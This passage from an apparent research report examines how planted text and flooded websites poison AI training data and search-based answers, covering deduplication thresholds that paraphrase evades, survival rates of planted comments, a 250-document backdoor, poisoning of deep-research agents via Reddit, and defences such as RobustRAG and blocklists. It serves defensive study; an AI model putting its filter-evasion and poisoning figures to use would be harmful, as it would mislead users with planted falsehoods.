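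Even so, the model answered correctly less than a fifth of the time with either set, because it often declined to answer or gave a third answer. A flood can therefore prevent a correct answer even when the model doesn't repeat the planted claim. The result for identical copies also seems to conflict with *Whose Facts Win?*, where repetition had a strong effect. The tasks differed, and neither result is enough to predict how a commercial chatbot would treat copies.

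### The cases compared

The table applies the theory to the main cases. "What vouches for them" means whatever might lead a reader or a system to accept the source.

| Case | Identities created | Cost of each | What vouches for them | Route | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | More than 150 sites | Close to zero for a subdomain | Links from news sites, blogs and Wikipedia | Search, possibly training | Cited in 8% to 12% of audited answers; no effect on training shown |
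| Chinese scripted news | None; real newspapers carry the text | No new identities to pay for | The newspapers' own standing | Training | A test model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time |
| Israel's contractors | The Hanover Institute and seven or more other sites | A domain and hosting | Real institutions cited in the text | Search | Some citations; nobody compared answers with and without the sites |
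| Social Design Agency | A think tank and copies of Wikipedia | A domain and hosting | Copied reference pages and scholarship | Probably search | None measured |
| Apollo-9 wristband | Invented experts, rankings and a customer | Little beyond the software | The sites that carried the articles | Search | Two chatbots recommended it |
| Rabies story | Few or none; many real users joined in | A free account | A fake news site that repeated the joke | Search | DuckDuckGo's summary reported a false death |
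| Hot-dog ranking | None; one page under the author's own name | No new identity | The author's own website | Search | Google and ChatGPT repeated it within 24 hours |
| Planted brand preference | None in the experiment | None | Nothing; researchers added the text directly | Training | A gain of 18.7 points, or 3.3 after post-training |
| 250-document backdoor | None | None | Nothing; researchers added the text directly | Training | The trigger produced gibberish at every model size |

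The number of identities is a poor guide to the effect. Some of the clearest effects came from cases with no false identities, partly because researchers can measure an effect far more easily when they control the text themselves. The table therefore can't show that false identities are useless.

The brand experiment is based on a Sybil attack, although the training test didn't include one. Graf and colleagues imagine someone using browser automation to post comments on many other people's websites to get planted text into a corpus. They compare this to a botnet on a social network, where one controller runs many accounts through the same public features as ordinary users. Such comments would defeat the rule of one vote per domain, because they appear on honest domains and benefit from those sites' reputations. TrustRank has a similar weakness with unmoderated message boards, where spammers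 can post links to their own pages.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Mirrored websites are the closest match to Sybil attacks. When twenty Pravda sites carried the same story about a phone call from President Zelenskyy on one day, a system that counted sites would have counted one source as twenty. The invented reviewers of the Apollo-9 fit just as well, since their only purpose was to make a single program look like many people.

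China's newspapers fit the theory, except that each is a real organisation with its own staff, so they would all pass an identity check. But they aren't independent, because a central body tells them what to print. Douceur's result about vouching allows for several dishonest parties working together, but certification can't expose that kind of coordination. It also can't expose the coordination among the people on r/poisonai, who agree to tell the same lie.

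An attacker doesn't need false identities when one page is enough. No other page competed with Thomas Germain's ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, so a system that checked identities perfectly would still have found only that source and repeated it. The fault was accepting an uncorroborated claim. A backdoor doesn't need to outnumber ordinary pages either, because they don't contain its trigger. The 250 documents would presumably have worked just as well if they had all been published under one name.

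The number of planted pages also matters little when a search system ranks pages and the chatbot reads only the first few. One planted page ranked first could have more effect than a thousand that the chatbot never reads. How much extra sites help a flooder therefore depends on how a service ranks its sources and how much it trusts them.

The analogy is weakest for training. A corpus holds documents, not registered identities, and the training loss has no term for who wrote them. A million articles from one site have the same weight as identical articles spread over a million sites, provided they all enter the corpus. Inventing respectable sources also seems to add little, judging by Slocum and colleagues' experiments. A flooder who targets training therefore needs extra domains mainly as protection against filters, since a developer who blocks one site will still collect the articles from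 the rest.

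## How much planted text survives training-data filtering

Training pipelines can block domains, but most of their other filters ignore the domain and examine the text of each page. Developers built nearly all of these text filters to remove junk such as spam, menus, gibberish and copies, rather than fluent articles that are false.

### From a saved page to the training mix

Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, has one of the best documented pipelines. Suppose a crawler has saved an English article from a planted news site. Ettinger and colleagues first extract the text with Resiliparse, which drops menus and other boilerplate. They took this step from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which found that models trained on text extracted this way scored at least 2.5 points higher on its benchmarks than models trained on the plain text Common Crawl supplies.

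The article then goes through these steps:

| Step | What it was built to catch | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of words in web addresses | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% of all pages |
| Length limits | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbol limits | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition limits | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Line removal | Stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
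| Language identification | Pages that aren't in English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Runs of capital letters and similar oddities | 3.7% |
| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 67% of those left |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ in a header or footer | 23% of those left |
| Repeated passages | Boilerplate inside documents | 14% of the remaining text |
| Selection by topic and quality | Poor or less useful writing | About two thirds of those left |

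Only the blocklist depends on where the article appeared, and it would not normally exclude a political news site. An article of ordinary length in grammatical English should also pass the rules on length, symbols and repetition.

The quality classifier is the hardest step for a flooder to get past. Ettinger and colleagues trained this small program to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations, along with answers from a Reddit community that explains things in simple terms. The developers ranked the pages by score within each of 24 topics, discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The Hanover Institute's reports, which open with a question and a short answer, look a lot like the good examples. If they scored well, a model could train on each report several times.

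To choose filters for FineWeb, the other large open corpus, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained more than 70 small models on differently filtered text and kept the filters that raised benchmark scores. One of these removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Choosing filters by benchmark score works well for removing junk but can't be relied on to remove falsehoods. In the medical experiment described earlier, planted misinformation left the models' benchmark scores unchanged, so a filter that removed it might not have raised them.

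The same team built a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, by having a language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then training a classifier to predict the grades. They kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The grading instructions favor coherent writing that resembles a textbook but don't mention accuracy, so a carefully written fake encyclopedia could score well.

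### Copies and near-copies

Deduplication should be the filtering step that most affects a network like Pravda, which publishes the same stories on many sites. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the corpus, gives the same news article in several online newspapers as an example of the duplication to be removed. Exact deduplication compares a short code computed from each document's text. Changing one character changes the code, so a copy with a different footer passes this step.

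Near-duplicate detection is harder to escape. The usual method, MinHash, splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and records only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is *s*.

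The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Two documents match if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability *s*^*r*, so they fail to agree on all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes. With these settings, the program matches 98.8% of pairs that are 85% similar, 77% of pairs that are 75% similar, and about 5% of pairs that are 50% similar.

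It takes surprisingly little editing to reach 50%. Each changed word breaks the five sequences that contain it. If a writer replaces one word in every *k*, evenly spaced, the new version's similarity to the original is (1 − 5/*k*)/(1 + 5/*k*). With FineWeb's settings, that gives:

| Words replaced | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 96% |
| 1 in 30 | 71% | 63% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 21% |
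| 1 in 10 | 33% | 0.2% |

MinHash deduplication treats a full paraphrase as a new document because it shares hardly any five-word sequences with its source. The method works well for the text its users meant to remove. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) recommends it for templated pages, such as licences that differ only in a name and search engine filler repeated across websites. Language models have since made paraphrasing almost free, but developers still use the same settings. For example, *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a new Turkish corpus, uses 14 bands of 8 hashes.

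Looser settings flag more pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) uses 16 bands of 4, which flag almost two thirds of pairs that are 50% similar. But it then calculates the true similarity of each flagged pair and removes a document only if that similarity is at least 80%. A lower limit would also remove legitimate pages that quote the same speech or law at length.

A large flood of lightly edited copies is easier to catch than a small one, at least in FineWeb. If documents A and B both match C, Penedo and colleagues treat all three as one cluster and keep a single document. If a flooder published 1,000 versions of an article, each 50% similar to every other, each version would match about 53 others on average, and chains of matches would probably link nearly all of them into one cluster. Ettinger and colleagues check similarity directly within each cluster, which avoids deleting unrelated pages but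 would keep most of these versions.

Duplicates also get through when developers look for them only within parts of a corpus, whether to save computing power or to protect quality. Ettinger and colleagues divided their documents into 32 groups and looked for near-duplicates only within each group. If they assigned documents at random, 32 of a thousand near-identical copies could remain, one in each group. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each of 96 Common Crawl archives but not between them, so a page that appeared in every archive could enter the corpus 96 times. They had tried removing duplicates across all the archives, but this left the oldest ones with mostly adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Models trained on what remained of those archives did worse than models trained on the removed text.

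That experiment suggests that people copy good pages more often than bad ones. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, uses this by removing duplicates, then repeating some documents based on how many copies they had. A rule like this could again let a page gain weight in training by having more copies, which is the weakness that a Sybil attack exploits. Whether it helps a flooder in practice would depend on how well the pipeline detects copies made by one party.

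### Comments planted on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues estimated how many of their hypothetical attacker's automated comments would get through the whole Dolma 3 pipeline, using an analysis they call HALFLIFE. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages saved by Common Crawl in December 2025, replaced genuine comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, and ran the pages through the filters.

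They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still had one, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality filter, which makes 5.5% overall. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

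or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

The attacker would post far fewer comments than that, because a program can skip pages without a comment section. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of surviving, so the attacker would need to post around 6,300 for 250 to survive. Posting only on English-language pages would cut the number to around 2,600 if the other survival rates stayed the same.

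Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try more than 800,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. Moderators also delete comments, and Common Crawl has to revisit the page while the comment is still there.

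The wording of a comment had little effect on whether it survived filtering. One comment that passed claimed that there is no gravity in Australia. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite failed comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the pipeline scores the whole page, and a few dozen words hardly affect the score of a long article.

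Advertisements are another way to put text on other people's pages, but they almost never reach a corpus. Most websites leave an empty slot that the reader's browser fills by running an advertising network's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared, but three quarters were in frames, which are separate documents whose contents the surrounding page can't access. The little text outside the frames was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, which advertisers don't control.

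Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters, asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to plant a gibberish backdoor survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for another backdoor in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning and discards odd strings of characters, so rewriting is a useful defence against backdoors but a weak one against planted beliefs. It may also make a crude claim read like an encyclopedia entry.

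### Articles on a flooder's own websites

Text that a party publishes on its own websites has different odds of surviving filtering. The party doesn't need anyone's permission to publish, and text extraction is designed to keep the main article. The party also writes the whole page, so better writing can raise the page's quality score in a way that a better comment can't.

The one-in-eighty survival rate used earlier for content farms is too pessimistic for a well-written English article. Most of the documents that Ettinger and colleagues discarded were very short, badly formed or copies. Of the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication, about a third reached the final mix. At that rate, each surviving article in the earlier example would cost about one cent instead of 27. The rate for political articles may be lower because the developers gave extra weight to science and software.

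These odds apply only once a crawler has collected the article. A developer can also block the few domains of a network like Pravda far more easily than comments spread across thousands of legitimate websites.

### Removing Russian propaganda by subject

The Latvian company Tilde went further than most developers in filtering the training data for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* says the company first removed web domains linked to propaganda, using official bans such as those from Latvia's broadcasting regulator. It also excluded sources with more than four subdomains, a pattern it associates with spam.

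The remaining Russian text still contained what the developers call strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They used a statistical method, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, to sort the documents into 200 clusters based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. The content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus has 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so the filtering removed roughly 4 billion tokens if the deleted documents were of average length.

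Deleting by subject catches propaganda from domains that nobody has listed, even when it has been paraphrased, but it also deletes opposing views. A Russian journalist's investigation of the war, a historian's account of Stalin's purges and advice for gay teenagers could all fall into the deleted clusters. Russian law already suppresses much of this writing, and the filter would remove some of what remains.

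The paper's five benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam knowledge, and none measures whether the model repeats propaganda, so it is unclear what Tilde gained from the filter. Training a second model without the filter and asking both in Russian about the war would show the filter's effect. The deletion might also leave a gap that a few surviving propaganda articles could fill. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, adding good examples changed a model's behaviour more than removing bad ones did, so adding independent Russian journalism may work better than deleting the whole subject.

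### Labelling text with its source

A developer could include each document's source in the training data instead of deleting doubtful text. Ordinary pretraining leaves out an article's web address, so the model can only infer the source from the style.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn which source labels to trust. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking each alias to a person, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement began with one of two random strings, each representing a source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers, while those from the other always contradicted them.

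The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions. All the new statements were true and nobody had told the model which source to trust, but it later answered questions better about people introduced by the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but consistent, and larger in bigger models.

When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did best on statements carrying a third label that it had never seen. They could not explain this. If the same thing happened with web addresses, a flooder could escape a bad reputation by buying new domains, which would make the method less useful against flooding.

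Reliability in this experiment also means agreement with other training text. A thousand planted websites that repeat one another would therefore look reliable, as would state newspapers in a country without independent ones, and labels might teach a model to trust them. A comment planted on a respectable site would carry that site's label.

Developers have also tried source labels in pretraining to make it more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text so that the model also works without labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Quality scores and topic labels gave no such gain in that study, but in *Beyond URLs* (2025)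 they helped if they were detailed enough.

The labels can also hurt performance. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels did worse when a prompt gave them little context, because they had not learned as well to infer the type of text themselves. This could affect chatbots, since many of the questions people ask them are short.

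These pretraining experiments measured how well or how fast models learn, not whether they resist false claims. A direct test would plant the same claim on domains with good records, bad records and no records, train one model with labels and another without, and compare how strongly each model asserts the claim.

### What stricter filtering would cost

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments before filtering, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare captures of a page to find newly added text. Stripping comments would stop the attack they studied, but it would also discard a lot of informal writing by ordinary people, including useful corrections and advice.

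Filters that favour polished prose already disadvantage some writers. Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational content, by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. On tweets in African American English, perplexity rose from 247 with FineWeb to 575 with FineWeb-Edu. On tweets by white Americans, it rose from 99 to 192. Educational filtering therefore increased perplexity more for the dialect that the models already handled less well.

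Small languages are easier to flood because they have little text. The Somali corpus contains about 964,000 documents after deduplication, so 10,000 planted pages would make up about 1% of the total. The shortage of text also makes deleting pages more harmful. A developer who blocked every state outlet would lose almost a fifth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, including any harmless ones, such as weather reports and recipes. Giving these pages less weight would lose less than deleting them.

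A propaganda filter also requires somebody to decide what counts as propaganda, and developers often rely on someone else's judgment. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers used UT1, a blocklist with a category for fake news. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools usually use UT1 to control pupils' internet access, and both people and automated programs add sites to it. A list that suits schools may be a poor guide to what a model should know. Tilde relies on official bans, so its grounds are at least public, but a developer in Moscow could do the same with the Russian government's list of banned sites.

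Outsiders can dispute Tilde's choices because the company described them. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their data selection methods as trade secrets, even when they release the finished model. Secrecy can help defend against planted text, because an attacker can test text against published filters before posting it. Such testing gave the attacker little advantage in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but they tested only comments, and the owner of a whole page might benefit more.

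Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company's filters work. A researcher can run the 40,000 archived Pravda pages through the Dolma 3 filters and count how many pass. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could do the same with its own filters and publish the count for each known network, without revealing how the filters work.

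## How AI answer services rank and trust their sources

A training pipeline normally discards a page's web address before a model learns from the text. A service that searches the web still has the address when its model writes an answer, so it can use domain trust, the weight a system gives a page because of the site it appears on. Domain trust could stop a well-written false claim that passes every text filter. It is much less useful when nobody has yet assessed the site.

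### From question to cited answer

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the process in three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. These are deep-research agents, programs that run many searches on a subject and write a report with citations. An ordinary chatbot with search takes similar steps on a smaller scale.

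A language model first turns the user's question into search queries, which the user may never see. A search engine then finds matching pages in its index and ranks them. On average, STORM retrieved 28 different pages per question and OmniThink retrieved six.

The system then chooses which passages to give the model. Co-STORM joins the results and cuts them off at 1,000 words per turn. OmniThink splits them into pieces of about 1,000 characters, represents the meaning of each piece as a list of numbers, and picks the three pieces closest in meaning to each section of the report. Neither method takes account of who published the text. The model then writes the report from the chosen passages and adds citations.

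Domain trust could enter at any of these steps:

| Step | How domain trust could enter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | The model adds the name of a trusted body to the query | That body may have published nothing on the subject |
| Searching the index | The operator leaves out banned domains | Copies remain on other domains |
| Ranking | Sites with a good reputation score higher | The planted page may have no competitor |
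| Choosing passages | The system skips doubtful sites | It may skip the only accurate page |
| Writing | The model sees the publisher's name and gives the claim more or less weight | Anyone can invent a respectable name |

The weakness in ranking is easy to see with a simple score that adds a page's relevance to its trust, multiplied by a weight *w*:

score = relevance + *w* × trust

Suppose a service scores each page by adding its relevance to *w* times its trust. If a planted page has a relevance of 0.9 and a trust of 0.1, and a newspaper article has 0.6 and 0.9, the newspaper ranks first when *w* is above 0.375. But if the newspaper never covered the subject, the planted page ranks first whatever the value of *w*. To handle such data voids, where reliable pages on a subject are missing, a service needs a minimum level of trust below which it won't use a page at all.

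Companies disclose little about how they use domain trust. Google's spam policies cover its AI answers but don't specify how much a site's reputation counts. In July 2026, Euronews asked several companies about Russian propaganda in their models' answers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it has teams working against low-credibility and covert influence operations, and that a person familiar with Anthropic described Claude as designed to present a range of perspectives when a source may have an agenda. Neither explained how a site gains or loses trust.

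Outsiders can infer a little from citations. When Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to two commercial agents, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research were to platforms where users write the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figure was 0.4% (three of 748). The two companies clearly treat such pages differently, but the citations don't show whether the difference arises when the agents search, choose passages or write the answer.

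### What models find convincing

When retrieved pages disagree, the answer depends on how the model weighs them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested this with real web pages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page's relevance to the question mattered far more than its style. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question substantially raised the chance that the model would adopt the page's answer. Adding scientific references or a confident tone made no difference or slightly lowered that chance. Citing sources did increase a page's share of the answer in the first GEO experiment, but that experiment measured how much space a page received, not whether the model adopted its position.

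Unlike the 2024 test, which varied the text, *Whose Facts Win?* varied the publisher. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the models' answers. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

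Models take some account of the source, but in this test they had only a name and sometimes an audience figure to go on. They gave more weight to the "Civil Registry" of an imaginary town, although it had no record of accuracy. Someone flooding the web can exploit this by choosing a name like the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. A preference for government sources would also help a government that spreads falsehoods under its own name.

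Repetition affected the models' answers more than a source's reputation did. When two social media accounts supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a different one, all 13 models favored the accounts' table, an average shift of 34 percentage points. Printing one account's table twice had nearly as large an effect, 30 points. But when the researchers printed the table once and named both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the agency's table. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. An answer service could therefore weaken a flood by merging identical passages and listing their publishers together, although paraphrases would be harder to merge.

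The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preferences among sources. They have not shown that the method works on ordinary web pages, which differ in wording and plausibility. The 13 models were also older than today's leading ones and had to pick an answer without reasoning first.

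A newer benchmark, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), uses fictional scenarios to test how models respond to signs that a source is reliable or independent. It cautions that sensitivity to these signs doesn't guarantee good judgment, and that someone could steer a model with misleading descriptions of sources.

### User-written pages in deep research

Zhang and colleagues found that a deep-research agent's searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running many searches may not protect it from any one bad page. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the three open systems retrieved came from user-written platforms, mostly Reddit, and some appeared for many different questions on a subject.

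The researchers tested the danger without changing the live web by intercepting the search results and adding a short recommendation for something fictitious, such as a restaurant, to one user-written page per subject. The systems retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report mentioned the invented name in 38% to 51% of those runs. Across all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%.

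Among runs that retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suggest that the models were more sceptical of an unknown currency. In a separate test of 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, one system recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. By then, moderators of a supplements community on Reddit had reported real attempts of this kind and changed their rules.

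These rates may not apply to commercial products. The open systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the researchers chose subjects on which people often seek advice from other users. For Reddit threads, the systems usually received only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks simple programs from fetching its pages. A snippet that short can easily hide that a post is a joke or that everyone who replied disagreed with it. But even when given whole threads, the systems still mentioned the invention in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved it.

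Filters also did badly. The planted text was more fluent than real users' posts, so a filter against odd-looking text would have removed real posts instead. The finished reports did not look unusual either, because most of each report stayed the same.

Blocking eight platforms with user-written content stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this harms the reports, but the harm they measured in Co-STORM was slight, with the average quality score falling from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 and the sources becoming a little less varied. The researchers point out that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could fail to reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Someone trying to cancel a broadband contract may learn more from other customers than from the company's website.

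### Blocking sanctioned Russian outlets

Sanctioned Russian media should be the easiest sources to block, because the European Union has already named them. According to Science Feedback, the European Commission clarified in May 2024 that the sanctions also forbid making their content available to EU audiences through search engines.

In an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published in October 2025, Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. This category includes official channels, state media such as RT, and sites with hidden links to the state, so not every citation involved a sanctioned outlet. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

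ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. Gemini sometimes refused to answer biased questions. It also didn't always link to the sources it mentioned, which may have lowered its count. A chatbot can cite few Russian sources and still be inaccurate. In the earlier Manchester and Bern study, Gemini never cited the Pravda network but gave most of the false answers.

In July 2026 Nilsson-Julien reported on a study by the British think tank Demos of a single sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products, and questioned five companies' models about them in three languages. The study covered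 3,000 answers, according to co-author Miller in *AI Manipulation*.

In 16.6% of the answers, the models endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims. The questions came from the foundation's own unusual stories, which few other sources would cover, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI objected that the study had tested a retired model for developers, not ChatGPT. Mistral, a French company whose model was also tested, drew a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished product.

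Tests of released chatbots also found that sanctions were not keeping the material out. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots directly for content from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, and Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after initially resisting, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Only Meta AI refused, which suggests that companies can block at least direct requests for known outlets.

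Larger figures often reflect broader definitions. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), an audit by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, examined answers about several international conflicts and found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of them, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The audit used different questions and a different category of source from ISD's, so its higher figure is not evidence of an increase from ISD's 18%.

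### Why mirrors weaken a blocklist

A blocklist compares domain names, so an article from a blocked site gets through if it appears on a different domain. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT and Sputnik use mirror sites, which are identical copies of their pages on domains that nobody has blocked. Reposting on other sites also gets around a block on RT's own domain. ISD found that ChatGPT answered questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing the same English RT article, which an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

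Whoever acts faster has the advantage. If a party opens a new mirror every *d* days and the blocklist takes *t* days to add each one, about *t*/*d* mirrors are unblocked at any time. With a new mirror every week and a delay of 30 days, about four are unblocked. At the $10 a domain assumed earlier, the domains would cost about $520 a year. New domains usually rank low at first, which gives defenders some time, but a link from an established site can shorten that period.

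A service could also block text that closely matches a banned article wherever it appears. This would catch exact mirrors, but not necessarily the Pravda network's machine translations. Only two links in ISD's audit led to that network, but its content could still have reached answers through sites the researchers didn't recognise. An audit of this kind can count only the domains that somebody has already identified, so it will make a blocklist look more effective than it is.

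Blocking known domains is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes the simplest route, but it works only if people apply the list. UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds* reports that ISD found most sanctioned Kremlin-linked sites were still accessible in Europe.

### Answering from each passage separately

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any one passage can influence an answer, without the service needing to know which sites are bad. The model answers the question several times, each time from a separate passage or small group of passages. One version of the system then collects the keywords from these answers, discards the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Each answer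 counts only once towards a keyword, however often it repeats the word.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and takes one answer from each. If *u* passages lead to the correct answer, *m* are planted, and the system keeps keywords that appear in at least *T* answers, it keeps only the correct answer when

*m* < *T* ≤ *u*

A suitable *T* exists only if correct passages outnumber planted ones. This is what happens with two planted passages and with seven:

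| | Two planted | Seven planted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the correct keyword | 6 | 3 |
| Answers with the planted keyword | 2 | 7 |
| Answers with neither | 2 | 0 |
| Thresholds that keep only the correct keyword | 3 to 6 | None |

If two of ten passages are planted, a threshold of three votes removes the false keyword, because the planted passages can supply only two. This holds whatever those passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. At least three of the other eight passages must still support the correct answer.

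If a data void has three honest pages, planted pages fill the other seven places in the results. A threshold of three or less then keeps both the true and the false keyword, one from four to seven keeps only the false one, and one of eight or more removes both. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee a correct answer from the passages alone once planted passages outnumber useful ones. They consider a small number of planted pages realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That assumption is reasonable for popular subjects, but floods do most of their damage on obscure ones.

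RobustRAG, a defense against planted passages, can guarantee correct answers to fewer questions than it normally gets right. On one set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, about the same as an ordinary system, but could guarantee a correct answer under attack for only 38%. The main tests allowed only one planted passage in ten. Against two known types of attack, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

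Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages, but they reduce the protection. With ten useful passages read one at a time, the correct answer still has a majority if an attacker replaces up to four of them. With five groups of two, an attacker can corrupt a majority of the groups by planting three passages in different groups.

Grouping results by owner would defend better against a flood. If the service knew that one party ran all seven planted sites, it could put their passages in one group, leaving one planted vote against three honest ones. RobustRAG groups neighbouring results instead, so its guarantee counts seven sites with one owner as seven separate sources. To group by owner, a service would have to find out who is behind each site, which is a harder problem.

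### Strict trust lists

A service could instead use only sites on an approved list. According to DFRLab, Ukrainian civil society organisations have published "White Lists" of media they consider accurate, partly in response to Russian propaganda. Such a list automatically excludes new mirror sites because nobody has approved them. In a data void, the service would cite nothing rather than cite the pages planted there.

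A strict list of approved publishers would do the most harm to honest newcomers. It would shut out a new local newspaper or a specialist's blog, much as TrustRank gave no trust to sites without incoming links. Established publishers would keep their visibility even on subjects they cover badly. Approved publishers may also block the service's crawler, leaving the service with less reliable sites or none.

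Trusted domains can also carry untrustworthy text. Wikipedia would be on most lists of trusted domains, but Zhang and colleagues recount how one editor of its Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. They also cite an industry analysis in which Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Approving either site means approving text from almost anyone who joins it. Content farms also buy established domains, so a domain may have changed owners since it was approved.

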